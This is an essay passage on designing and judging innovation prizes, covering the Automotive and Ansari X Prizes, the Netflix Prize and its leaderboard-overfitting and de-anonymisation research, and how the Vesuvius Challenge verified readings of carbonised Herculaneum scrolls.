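Suppose a sponsor sets the threshold at 1,000 tonnes of net removal. A team stores an estimated 1,200 tonnes, give or take 15%, and emits 150 in the process. Its net removal is an estimated 1,050 tonnes, but the true figure could be anywhere from 870 to 1,230. The team wins if the rules use the central estimate, but not if they use the bottom of the range. With the same emissions and margin of error, a team would have to store an estimated 1,150 tonnes to win under the first rule and about 1,350 under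 the second, which is over a sixth more.

### Prize theory and a real prize

For *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues followed the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize while it was running. The prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a US gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. The researchers watched events, interviewed and surveyed participants, and compared the results with economic theory and official advice. They found that practice departed from theory on how difficult it is to specify the target, what motivates entrants, and how much governing a prize needs.

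Balkinization's *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014), by Murray and the legal scholar Michael Burstein, reports that the organisers wanted an ambitious target for fuel efficiency but did not know what the number should be. They had to consult automotive engineers, environmental scientists, safety experts and others over several rounds. In a small field, some of the people who know enough to advise on a target may also want to compete for it. The technology then developed in ways the rules had not anticipated, and some entries could no longer sensibly compete with one another. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the contest began with one class of car and one race, and that the organisers later split it into two divisions and added two more races.

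Theorists usually treat a prize as payment in place of a patent, large enough to draw out an efficient amount of effort. The automotive entrants could keep their patents. Many said they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive. The contest opened with 111 teams and 136 vehicles, mostly paid for by team members, their families and friends. Together the teams spent far more than the total prize money, and three teams each spent more than they could have won.

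Running all this was expensive. Murray told MIT News that governments accept that grant programmes need whole agencies, but tend to assume a prize costs no more than the prize money.

The study is much stronger evidence about how a target gets written than about what the prize achieved. If experts in a field as old as car design needed several rounds to agree on a target, a sponsor in a newer field should expect to get its first version wrong. The study covers a single prize and relies partly on entrants' accounts of their own motives. It does not show that the contest produced better cars than a grant programme would have, or that anyone wanted to buy them.

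### Hedges and trust

Sponsors can protect themselves against a badly chosen target in several ways. Most of these let them change or back out of the original promise, and entrants who notice this may be less willing to rely on it.

Insurance is an exception, because it can make the promise to pay more credible. Scientific American's *How the Ansari X Prize Altered the Trajectory of Human Spaceflight* reports that the foundation announced its $10 million prize without enough money to pay it, and did not find the Ansari family until 2002. Teams that started before then risked competing for a prize the foundation might not be able to pay. Marginal Revolution's *Funding the X-Prize* (2007) repeats an account from Tom Vander Ark, then the foundation's president, that the funders paid a premium to an insurer, which agreed to pay the purse if anyone won. The premium was very low because experts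 at Boeing and McDonnell Douglas told the insurer that a win was basically impossible within any reasonable time.

If an insurer puts the chance of a win at 2%, it breaks even on a $10 million purse with a premium of $200,000. At 30%, the break-even premium is $3 million. Insurance is therefore cheapest when experts think the target is far too hard. They will usually be right, so the Ansari funders were lucky that the experts were wrong in their case.

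An insurer also has good reason to insist on clear proof. Claims Journal's *From Golf Greens to Sausage Fests* (2025) describes precautions for sporting prizes, including an independent observer for a hole-in-one and video of a half-court basketball shot. A spaceflight can meet that standard fairly easily, but an insurer would be foolish to cover a prize that depended on a panel's opinion. Once the policy is in place, the sponsor probably can't lower the threshold or extend the deadline without the insurer's consent. This protects the leading team but may leave the others with an impossible target.

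Extensions help teams that are late but hurt any that paid extra to be on time. If a lunar team buys an earlier, more expensive rocket launch to meet the deadline and the organisers then give its rivals another year, it has wasted the extra money. After several extensions, teams may also plan on the next one. The Google Lunar organisers eventually had to either disappoint the finalists or run a contest whose deadline nobody believed.

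Smaller awards can salvage something from a contest whose target proves too hard. If the sponsor promises them in advance, teams can count on them when deciding whether to enter, rather than having to trust the sponsor to be generous after seeing the entries. *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off* (Davies, 2011) describes revised rules under which, if nobody won outright, the purse would go to the best entries for accuracy, completeness and phasing (working out which of a pair of chromosomes carries each variant). NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, a contest for small rockets that could take off and land vertically, had an easier and a harder level from the start, and unclaimed money rolled over to the following year. Nobody won in 2006 or 2007, but teams had won both levels by the end of 2009.

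Cancellation is hardest on entrants. Diamandis could return the $10 million for the genomics prize to its donors because XPRIZE had not yet signed its final agreements with the teams. Harvard Medical School's *Organizers cancel Archon Genomics X Prize* reports that the cancellation came two weeks before the teams were due to begin. The decision saved the donors from paying for progress that was mostly happening anyway, but it also showed future entrants that an XPRIZE purse was not secure until the contract was signed.

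Changing the rules partway through need not drive teams away. Masur (2014), in *Prizes and Grants*, notes that only a few disgruntled participants left the automotive prize, despite frequent and sometimes major rule changes. Burstein and Murray attribute this to a process the teams considered fair and inclusive. Masur doubts that large companies competing mainly for money would be as tolerant, because they would want to know from the outset that the rules were favourable and would stay so. The automotive teams had mostly entered for other reasons and could enjoy competing even after the rules changed.

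## Can a score be trusted when thousands of entrants optimise it?

Netflix kept its 10% target throughout the contest, and a program could check whether an entry had reached it. This spared the company most of the arguments over rules and judges that troubled the XPRIZEs. But a team could submit repeatedly and adjust its predictions after each score. With thousands of teams doing this for years, some scores could rise with little improvement in predicting what people like.

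### The Netflix contest

Netflix gave entrants ratings from over 480,000 customers on nearly 18,000 films. Each record contained a customer number, a film, a date and a rating. Netflix held back 2.8 million of the same customers' most recent ratings, so teams had to predict later opinions from earlier ones.

To see how the error measure worked, suppose a customer gives three films 4, 2 and 5 stars, and a program predicts 3.5, 2.5 and 3. The errors are −0.5, 0.5 and −2, so

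RMSE = √((0.25 + 0.25 + 4) / 3) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

A program that missed each rating by one star would have the same total error of three stars, but an RMSE of only 1.

The 10% target meant cutting Cinematch's RMSE by less than a tenth of a star. Teams achieved most of that reduction in the first year. Lathia's *Netflix: Winners and Losers* (2007) reports that the team BellKor won the first Progress Prize with an 8.43% improvement by blending 107 sets of predictions. The remaining 1.57 percentage points took almost two more years.

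To collect the $50,000, BellKor had to let Netflix publish a description from which a competent programmer could reproduce its results. A later winner also had to explain how it had improved on the previous winner. The leaders therefore revealed their methods to rivals in 2007 and 2008, which limited the secrecy that a winner-takes-all contest encourages.

Blending also gave teams a strong reason to merge. If two programs have the same RMSE, σ, their errors average zero and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the average of their predictions has an RMSE of

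σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

If two programs each have an RMSE of 0.88 and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging their predictions would lower the RMSE to about 0.869. That 1.3% improvement is more than a Progress Prize required, and neither team would need a new idea. Averaging gains nothing if the programs make identical errors, so a weaker team with an unusual method could be a more useful partner than a strong team with a familiar one.

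In June 2009 three leading groups, BellKor, BigChaos and Pragmatic Theory, submitted a joint entry as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. Lathia (2009), in *Netflix Prize Nearly Finished?*, puts its improvement at 10.05% and notes that researchers had just been debating whether 10% was possible. Teams in the coalition, or earlier combinations of them, held five of the top ten places on the leaderboard.

The entry started the final 30 days, during which many of the remaining teams merged into a rival called The Ensemble. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives the final scores. On 26 July, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored an RMSE of 0.8554 on the public quiz ratings. Twenty minutes later, The Ensemble submitted predictions that scored 0.8553. Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire* reports that The Ensemble took the lead with four minutes to go.

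But the prize depended on the secret test ratings, on which both teams scored 0.8567. The rules required scores to be rounded to four decimal places and ranked the earlier entry first in a tie, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million. The winning team had seven members, led by two current employees and one former employee of AT&T Labs (Lohr, 2010, *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*).

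These scores could not show which team had the better method. Each half of the held-back data contained about 1.4 million ratings. If prediction errors are roughly normal, chance differences in which ratings fell into a half would move an RMSE by about 0.0005, five times the gap between the teams on the quiz. Much of that variation cancels when comparing the teams, because both were scored on the same ratings, but a tie to four decimals still doesn't separate them. Netflix needed a tiebreaker, and submission time was easy to check.

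### How to reach 60% by guessing

Teams got feedback from the quiz ratings, but the test ratings decided the prize. Netflix never told teams which ratings belonged to which set. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, uses a similar split between a public and a private leaderboard, and the ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows why the split matters. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can climb a public leaderboard by guessing at random and watching the scores. A slightly modified version of the attack is easy to work through by hand.

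Suppose a contest's leaderboard scores entries on all 4,000 of its hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for each label, submits them all and records the scores.

A sheet of random guesses gets 2,000 of the 4,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of √4000/2, or about 32. Most sheets therefore score within a percentage point or so of 50%. The differences between scores are due to luck, but each score still gives some information about the hidden labels, because a sheet with 2,030 correct answers matches them slightly more than half the time.

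The entrant next reverses every sheet that scored below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A sheet with 1,970 right answers becomes one with 2,030, and every sheet now has at least 2,000 right. The average excess over 2,000 is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π), or about 25 answers, so the average sheet now has 50.63% of its answers right.

Finally, the entrant takes a majority vote of the 400 sheets on each label. Each sheet has a 50.63% chance of being right about any label, so on average 202.5 of the 400 votes are correct. The standard deviation is √400/2, or 10, so the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the 200 votes needed for a tie. Under a normal approximation, the majority has about a 60% chance of being right, so the combined sheet should score about 2,400 out of 4,000.

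The entrant has still learned nothing about the subject, despite the visible score of 60%. On a fresh set of labels, the original and reversed guesses are no better than coin tosses, so their majority vote is right half the time.

For k submissions and n labels, the visible score is roughly

1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

as long as k is well below n. Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the false gain, while quadrupling the number of labels halves it.

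| Random sheets submitted | Visible score, 4,000 labels | Visible score, 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 51% |
| 400 | 60% | 52% |
| 1,600 | 69% | 54% |

The usual guarantees about test scores fail here because the entrant built the last sheet, the majority vote, from earlier scores on the same labels. If someone had fixed 400 sheets in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 400 at once) gives a 95% chance that every score would be within 3.5 percentage points of its true value, but the majority-vote sheet's score is off by 10 points.

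Honest entrants can do something similar by accident. A team that tries hundreds of small changes to its program and keeps those that raise the public score will keep some that only happened to suit the quiz data. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means fitting the peculiarities of one data set so closely that performance on new data gets worse.

In a simulation based on the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with a $3 million purse, a version of the attack climbed from about 146th place on the public leaderboard to sixth within 700 submissions. One team in the actual contest made 671 submissions. The simulation used modelled labels because the real ones were secret, so the exact places mean little.

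### Sealed answers and limits on submissions

The best defence is to decide the prize on answers that have never contributed to any published score. The sheet that scored 60% in the worked attack would score 50% on such answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which presents another way to extract hidden labels from scores, recommends the same rule. It also notes that some contests run by another company, DrivenData, were at the time scoring entrants on examples used throughout the competition.

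A sealed set uses up data. In their experiments, Blum and Hardt assumed 12,000 labels, with 4,000 used for the leaderboard and 8,000 held in reserve. The sponsor could have used those 8,000 to give entrants better feedback or more training examples, and can't reuse them in another contest once entrants have had scores from them. A sealed set also doesn't protect the public ranking from entrants who optimise for it, which matters if a high place helps someone get a job or discourages a rival from continuing.

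Entrants also have to compete without knowing exactly how well they are doing. During the last month of the Netflix Prize, neither leading team could see its test score. The Ensemble finished first on the only public ranking but did not win the prize.

Limiting submissions addresses the problem more directly, because the false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Netflix originally made each team wait a week between submissions and later allowed one a day. Submitting the 400 sheets in the worked attack would take more than seven years at the original rate and about 13 months at the later one. The change made the contest easier to exploit, but it also let honest teams test ideas seven times as often.

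Entrants can get around a daily submission limit by registering more than once. In 2007 Lathia noticed that BellKor's nearest rival on the leaderboard was called KorBell, and assumed the second name was meant to evade the limit. Netflix's rules allowed one person to belong to several teams, which made this hard to prevent. Merging teams has a similar effect, since the new team can use every score its members have already received.

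Rounding the published scores stops the attack only if the rounding is so coarse that it also hides most honest improvements. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points.

The size of the quiz set was probably Netflix's strongest protection. In a yes-or-no contest with 1.4 million labels, 1,000 random submissions would raise the visible score by less than one percentage point. Star ratings need a different attack, so the exact figure doesn't apply to Netflix, but a large hidden set still helps.

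### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution is an algorithm they call the Ladder, which limits when the leaderboard shows a new score. The organiser chooses a margin, η. If a submission beats the team's best announced score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and an attacker's announced score has reached 51%. A new sheet of random guesses must score above 52% to change that score. With 4,000 labels, that is two and a half standard deviations above average and happens about once in 175 attempts. Every other attempt returns the same 51%, whether the sheet scored slightly above or below average, so the attacker can't tell which sheets to reverse.

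The guarantee covers an entrant who uses any strategy at all. With high probability, the announced score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most an amount proportional to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. The number of submissions matters much less under the Ladder because the error bound depends on log k, which grows slowly.

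The proof depends on counting the possible records of feedback an entrant could receive. With a margin of one point, the announced score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Each record needs only the dates of those improvements and the new scores, so there are far fewer possible records than if every submission returned a fresh number. Blum and Hardt can then apply the ordinary statistical bound to every sheet the entrant might have submitted under every possible record.

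With a small hidden set, the guarantee is too weak to be much use alone. For 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of more than 20 points even with the best choice of margin, which is more than the attack actually causes on an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee mainly shows that the error can't grow quickly as submissions accumulate. They also prove that, with k submissions and n labels, no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), because the best of many guesses will always look a little better than it is.

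The experimental results are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its margin by how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. Even after they adapted the attack to work better against the Ladder, the false gain was no larger than the best of the random sheets would get by luck. For 400 sheets on 4,000 labels, that means a visible score of about 52% instead of 60%.

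They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder gave almost the same rankings as Kaggle, with only a few places changing in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the method would do honest entrants little harm, though they might have behaved differently if they had received its feedback during the contest.

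The drawback is that a real improvement smaller than the margin produces no visible change. A team improving steadily in small steps may wait a long time for encouragement and can't tell which step helped. Multiple accounts are also a problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* found no contest using the Ladder or anything like it.

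### Little overfitting in practice

Sponsors may have seen little need to guard against overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most contests the two rose together, whereas if entrants had overfitted to the public labels, their public scores should have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

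The researchers looked most closely at 34 contests scored by the percentage of correct answers. The busiest received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were nearly identical. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest contests showed noticeable gaps between public and private scores, but these were only about one percentage point. In one of the two, the private scores were higher, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

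Five contests had larger average gaps, and each had an obvious defect. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. A fourth used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not divided the public and private examples at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Netflix's final scores fit this pattern. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored 10.09% better than Cinematch on the public quiz ratings and 10.06% better on the test ratings. Nearly three years of feedback had inflated the public result by perhaps 0.03 percentage points, and some of that difference may be chance.

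The attack and the Kaggle results are compatible because the attack is the worst an entrant could do, and most entrants have no reason to do it. Where a sealed set decides the prize, someone who makes 400 submissions of random guesses ends up with a useless entry. To win, a team has to build a program that works on new data, and teams normally start from the training examples rather than the leaderboard.

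Blum and Hardt offer a further explanation. Entrants follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it if they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest program is clearly better than their previous best.

Entrants' programs also tend to resemble one another, which makes the crowd less inventive but its scores more reliable. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, propose this similarity as one reason repeated testing does so little damage. Two programs that make nearly the same mistakes will get nearly the same score on any set of labels, so a thousand similar submissions reveal much less about the labels than a thousand random ones. Blum and Hardt saw this in the photograph contest, where the best entries mostly failed on the same examples.

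Some tasks are also harder to attack than a yes-or-no quiz. If each item has 100 possible labels, an entrant can't simply reverse a low-scoring sheet, because ruling out one label leaves 99. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting by reusing a test set becomes harder as the number of possible labels grows. Its own experiments concern software that automatically searches for the best settings of a learning program. About 60% of the searches showed no sign of having chosen settings that looked better on the tuning data but did worse on new data. The other 40% did, so the problem also occurs when a program does the optimising.

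Roelofs and colleagues' study of Kaggle shows that leaderboard scores are usually trustworthy when prize money depends on private labels, which removes most of the reward for overfitting to the public ones. The study is much weaker evidence about contests that pay for the public score itself, and it did not cover contests to predict a quantity, such as the Netflix Prize. Roelofs and colleagues also conclude that their results cast doubt on whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable, which goes further than a study of Kaggle can establish.

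### When the answers exist somewhere else

Sealing the test set doesn't protect answers that are also available elsewhere. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes a $10,000 Kaggle contest intended to help shelter animals find homes. The winning team had collected test answers from a public pet adoption website and disguised them in its entry. Kaggle disqualified the team after discovering the fraud. Limiting submissions would not have prevented it, because the team didn't need the leaderboard to learn the answers.

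Netflix faced a similar risk, since customers knew their own ratings and could share them. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, worked out how many customers an entrant would have to identify to gain a real advantage. No customer contributed more than nine of the held-back ratings, so a few customers sharing theirs would make no difference. They estimated that knowing the true ratings of just over 1% of customers would cut an RMSE of 0.87 by 0.01, about the gap between first and twentieth place at the time.

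Narayanan and Shmatikov's estimate treats the RMSE as if it fell in direct proportion to the share of known answers. Because of the square root, the required share is actually about 2.3%, or roughly 11,000 people if every customer in the data had ratings in the held-back set. Reaching that many would be a lot of work, but they thought an entrant might manage it by asking customers to upload their ratings in return for access to a website.

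Inspecting the code is a partial defence. Netflix's judges would probably have noticed a program that looked up stored answers. They would have found it harder to catch a team that used stolen ratings to choose between methods and submitted only the best one, because the final code could be legitimate.

Even without a leak, the test questions can help entrants predict the answers. Netflix listed the films that each customer had gone on to rate and hid only the number of stars. That list is evidence of the customer's tastes that a company deciding what to recommend next does not yet have. Using it broke no rule, but a method that relies on it may do worse in service than in the contest. Kaggle also releases its test examples without labels, and Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could use these examples to fit even the private set.

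### The people in the data

The ratings also belonged to people who had never entered the contest. Netflix replaced customers' names with random numbers and altered some ratings and dates. It told entrants that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find them in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov published a first draft showing that this was wrong two weeks after the data's release, according to their *An open letter to Netflix* (2010).

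Their method compares what an attacker knows about someone with every record in the data, giving more weight to obscure films. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the next best. Obscure films reveal more because few people have rated them. If one customer in 1,000 has rated a film, knowing that someone rated it cuts 480,000 candidates to 480. A second such film would leave only one or two people if the choices were independent.

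Narayanan and Shmatikov found that eight ratings and their dates were enough to identify 99% of the customers in the data, even when two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of customers, two ratings and dates accurate to within three days were enough. An attacker with no dates could still identify 84% from six correct ratings out of eight if the films were outside the 500 most popular, and a colleague might learn that much from a few conversations.

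They also tried the method on a few dozen people who had posted public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, and found two very strong matches. The best candidate for one of them was 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. From that person's Netflix record they could guess at political and religious views that the public ratings did not reveal. They could not independently confirm either match. The sample was too small to show how many customers an attacker could identify this way, but the test does show that the danger was more than theoretical.

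Netflix's alterations had done little to prevent this. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances and found them in the released data. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other. Altering the data more heavily would have protected customers better but also damaged the patterns entrants were supposed to find.

Netflix dismissed the research and in August 2009 announced a second contest with more personal data. Consumerist's *Netflix Cancels $1 Million Contest, Settles Privacy Lawsuit* (2010) lists the data as age, gender, postal code and rental history. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, raised concerns that October. A lawsuit followed. According to AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010), it accused Netflix of breaking a federal law against publicly sharing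 customers' video preferences.

Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the sequel in March 2010. In the letter closing the regulator's inquiry, Mithal (2010) records the company's promise to release any future data only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. The letter contains no finding on whether Netflix had broken the law.

Sharing the data in the first contest did Netflix almost no harm because its customers bore the risk. Narayanan and Shmatikov suggested using only customers who opted in, or keeping the data on an online system where researchers could analyse it without downloading the records. Volunteers might have different tastes from other customers, so a program that predicted their ratings well could do worse for everyone else. An online system would have to limit entrants' queries, since enough detailed answers about individual records would amount to releasing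 them. Restricting access by contract is simpler, but many of the 40,000 teams that entered the first contest might not have qualified.

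## How can experts check a win, and how can progress be paid for?

Netflix could score entries automatically because it already had the answers. The Vesuvius Challenge has nothing to compare its entries with, since nobody has read the scrolls for almost 2,000 years, so its organisers need experts to decide whether an entrant has recovered real writing. They also need people to keep working through many stages, most of which produce no readable text.

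Excavators found the scrolls in the 18th century in a villa at Herculaneum, near Naples. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports 659 catalogue entries for unopened material, including 179 scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, had spent two decades developing ways to read the scrolls from X-ray scans. In March 2023 he launched the contest with the technology entrepreneurs Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. EduceLab, Seales's research group, reports that the prize fund started at $200,000 and grew to $1 million with gifts from more than 30 people.

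### From scan to text

The work begins with scanning a rolled scroll at a particle accelerator, whose X-rays are powerful enough to produce a detailed 3D image. The image consists of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, and each voxel records only a brightness. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) explains that nothing in the scan shows which voxels belong to the same sheet.

Someone therefore has to trace one sheet of papyrus through the image, around every turn of the roll. Many layers are crushed together, and if the tracing slips onto a neighbouring layer, it breaks up any text it was following. Software then flattens the traced surface while distorting distances as little as possible.

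Finally, researchers use a machine-learning model to look for ink. This is difficult because the ink and the burnt papyrus are both mostly carbon and look much the same in X-ray scans. Researchers can train the model on fragments that broke off when people tried to open scrolls by hand. Infrared photographs show the ink on these fragments, so the model can learn how inked papyrus looks in a scan. It then marks likely ink inside a sealed scroll, and papyrologists, who study ancient papyri, try to read the result.

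### The 2023 grand prize

The original rules in Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)* required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15% missing or illegible. Each passage therefore needed at least 119 legible letters, for a total of 476. A letter counted only if a reader could identify it without help from the surrounding text. This restriction matters because papyrologists are good at filling gaps where there is no evidence of ink, just as anyone who reads English can supply the missing letter in "philos_phy".

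Judging had two stages. A technical team studied each method, ran the code and tried to reproduce the images. If the method held up, a separate team of six papyrologists judged whether the text was legible and plausible. The technical team could catch code that invented letters but might not notice impossible Greek, which the papyrologists could spot even though they couldn't audit a neural network.

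According to Scientific American's *AI Unravels Ancient Roman Scroll Charred By Volcano*, 18 submissions arrived in the final week, and the technical team passed 12 to the papyrologists. Only one fully met the criteria. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) reports that the papyrologists worked separately on anonymised entries, and each recovered more text from the winning entry than from any other. Its creators, the students Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger, won $700,000 after recovering parts of 15 columns, over 2,000 characters in total, from about 5% of the scroll. Most of the organisers had put the chance of success below 30%.

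Three other teams tied for second place and received $50,000 each. The rules had promised $100,000 for second place and $50,000 for third, but only to qualifying entries, so these payments depended on the organisers' generosity.

Seales and Friedman sat on the technical team, although they had founded the contest and badly wanted a winner. A later scan gave a check that relied much less on anyone's judgement. The 2023 entrants had used scans with voxels 7.91 micrometres across. Angelotti and colleagues scanned the same scroll with 2.4-micrometre voxels, about 36 times as many per unit of volume, and could see ink deposits directly in the image. The deposits matched the text that the panel had accepted. The organisers made this comparison themselves, but they have published the data, and the match is good evidence that the panel was right.

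### Ruling out invented letters

An ink-detection model can produce convincing letters where there is no ink. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* includes several precautions against this in its current rules.

Entrants must use software to generate every image from the scan and the traced surface, and may not add letters by hand, which would be the simplest fraud. An entrant could still train a model to memorise an invented picture, and reviewers who ran the code would get the same picture without detecting the fake. Entrants must therefore also publish their training data, and the reviewers may try the method on other scrolls.

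Honest entrants can fool themselves in a similar way. Many improve their models by pseudo-labelling, which means running a model, marking the faint shapes that look like ink, and training the model again on those marks. If an entrant mistakes random texture for the letter alpha and marks it, a model trained on that patch may return a clear alpha, making the guess look like a discovery. The rules prevent this by forbidding entrants from showing results from any region used for training. Overlap can also happen by accident. Vesuvius Challenge's awards list includes $250 for Miika Kestilä, who fixed a data leak in the software for training ink models in September 2026.

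A model is less able to invent letters if it processes only a tiny patch at a time. The 2023 rules discouraged patches wider than half a millimetre, which is much smaller than a letter. A model limited to patches that small can mislabel a crack as ink, but it can't use a learned letter shape to complete a broken alpha. The current rules allow larger patches if the entrant can show that the text is real, for example by finding plausible letters in a region that wasn't used to train the model.

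Entrants must also test their methods on scans whose text is already known, without training on that text. Reviewers may repeat the test on their own examples. A model that tends to invent letters should do badly on these tests. But a good result doesn't guarantee that the model will work on a new scroll, where the ink may look different.

Experts can also check whether the letters line up with the fibres of the papyrus. Scribes usually wrote parallel to the horizontal fibres, and a model inventing marks patch by patch would be unlikely to arrange them in straight rows along those fibres. Under the rules for smaller finds, entrants should therefore show the fibres along with the letters where possible.

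Entrants for the current grand prize may use up to eight hours of human input to unroll a scroll, though they can spend as long as they like making general training data. The limit leaves less room to steer a tracing towards a hoped-for reading, but its main purpose is to stop a team from winning with a method too expensive to repeat. The tracing behind the 2023 text cost more than $100 per square centimetre. At that price, a scroll 10 metres long and 20 centimetres high would cost over $2 million to trace.

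Once an entry passes the technical review, one or more papyrologists independently score each column. A column counts only if at least 70% of its surviving letters are legible. The rules are less clear about what happens when several teams qualify. One clause ranks entries that are under review at the same time by their number of legible lines, but another gives the prize to whoever submitted first.

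Judges this cautious will sometimes reject real text. The organisers write that they would "rather be slow than wrong", and for one prize they promise to pay later if a method they rejected turns out to be right.

### How small prizes fed the 2023 win

In early 2023 the main obstacle was tracing. The organisers offered prizes for better tracing software, and in a later round they told entrants that they would give heavy weight to tools their tracers used. Schilliger won three of these prizes. The organisers also hired a small full-time team to trace the papyrus, and by July it had flattened hundreds of square centimetres. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) credits the contestants' software with making this possible.

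Casey Handmer, another contestant, spent hours looking at the flattened sheets and noticed a cracked texture that seemed to form letters. He described it in a blog post and later received $10,000. In the evenings, Farritor began training a model on the cracks, using each new find to improve it. In August the model revealed the word *porphyras*, "purple". The papyrologists independently marked the same 13 letters, though with varying confidence, and Farritor won $40,000 for the first letters from inside a scroll.

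Nader started from models built for a $100,000 Kaggle contest on detecting ink in the detached fragments. They didn't work on the sealed scrolls, so he adapted them. He won a small prize for the idea and then $10,000 for a clearer image of the same word. Nader had seen Farritor's early results and knew where to look, although the organisers describe his discovery as independent. He still used a different method, which makes the reading more credible.

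Farritor and Nader's code became public in October, less than three months before the grand prize deadline. They then joined Schilliger, whose automatic tracing software, another product of the contest, formed part of the winning entry.

That October, the organisers thought that almost everything they had done had been necessary, and wondered whether progress is more fragile than it looks in hindsight. One contest can't settle the question. Handmer needed traced sheets to find the cracks, but somebody might have written good enough tracing software without a prize.

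### Missed targets and a complete scroll

For 2024 the organisers raised the target from 5% of one scroll to 90% of each of four. Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* offered only $100,000 for this, a seventh of the previous top prize, and set aside an estimated $350,000 for monthly awards. It offered another $100,000 for retracing the 2023 text with no more than four hours of human work, and $30,000 for the first 25 letters from each of three unread scrolls.

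Nobody met any of these targets. Two teams came close on automatic tracing, but papyrologists who reviewed their anonymised results found slightly less readable text than in 2023. Vesuvius Challenge's *Awarding the amazing autosegmentation work from 2024* reports that each team received $30,000 instead. The organisers also received serious submissions for the first letters and titles of other scrolls, but could not confirm any of the text.

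The next, smaller success came in May 2025, when contestants Marcel Roth and Micha Nowak won $60,000 for finding the first title inside a sealed scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *$60,000 First Title Prize Awarded!*, Sean Johnson, a member of the organisers' research team, also found the title around the same time.

The complete scroll announced in June 2026, PHerc. 1667, was one of those whose prize for first letters went unclaimed in 2024. "Complete" means all that survives. Earlier attempts to open the scroll had destroyed its outer layers, leaving a core 8 centimetres high out of an original 19 to 24. Nine papyrologists read the lower parts of 22 columns, which appear to come from a Stoic work on ethics. About 860 square centimetres of writing surface survived, including 33 square centimetres where the papyrologists could see traces of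 ink but not decipher them securely.

The organisers' research team did this work, but Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) notes that most of its members had started as contestants. At least eight of the preprint's 27 authors had won prizes. The first author, Giorgio Angelotti, received $1,000 for open-source software in November 2023. Johnson was working for Wisconsin's Department of Corrections and had never programmed in Python when he read about the contest, according to Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls*. He taught himself, shared a runner-up prize in 2023 and later joined the staff.

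In 2025 the organisers had offered $200,000 for reading an entire scroll, but their awards list shows no such payment. They had found many of the people and much of the software through the contest, but then they hired those people and gave them better scans. PHerc. 1667 is therefore weak evidence that independent teams competing for a prize could have read a whole scroll.

The checking was also less independent than in 2023. All nine papyrologists co-authored the preprint and list the Vesuvius Challenge as an affiliation. But they marked uncertain letters in the transcription, and other scholars can compare the transcription with the published images.

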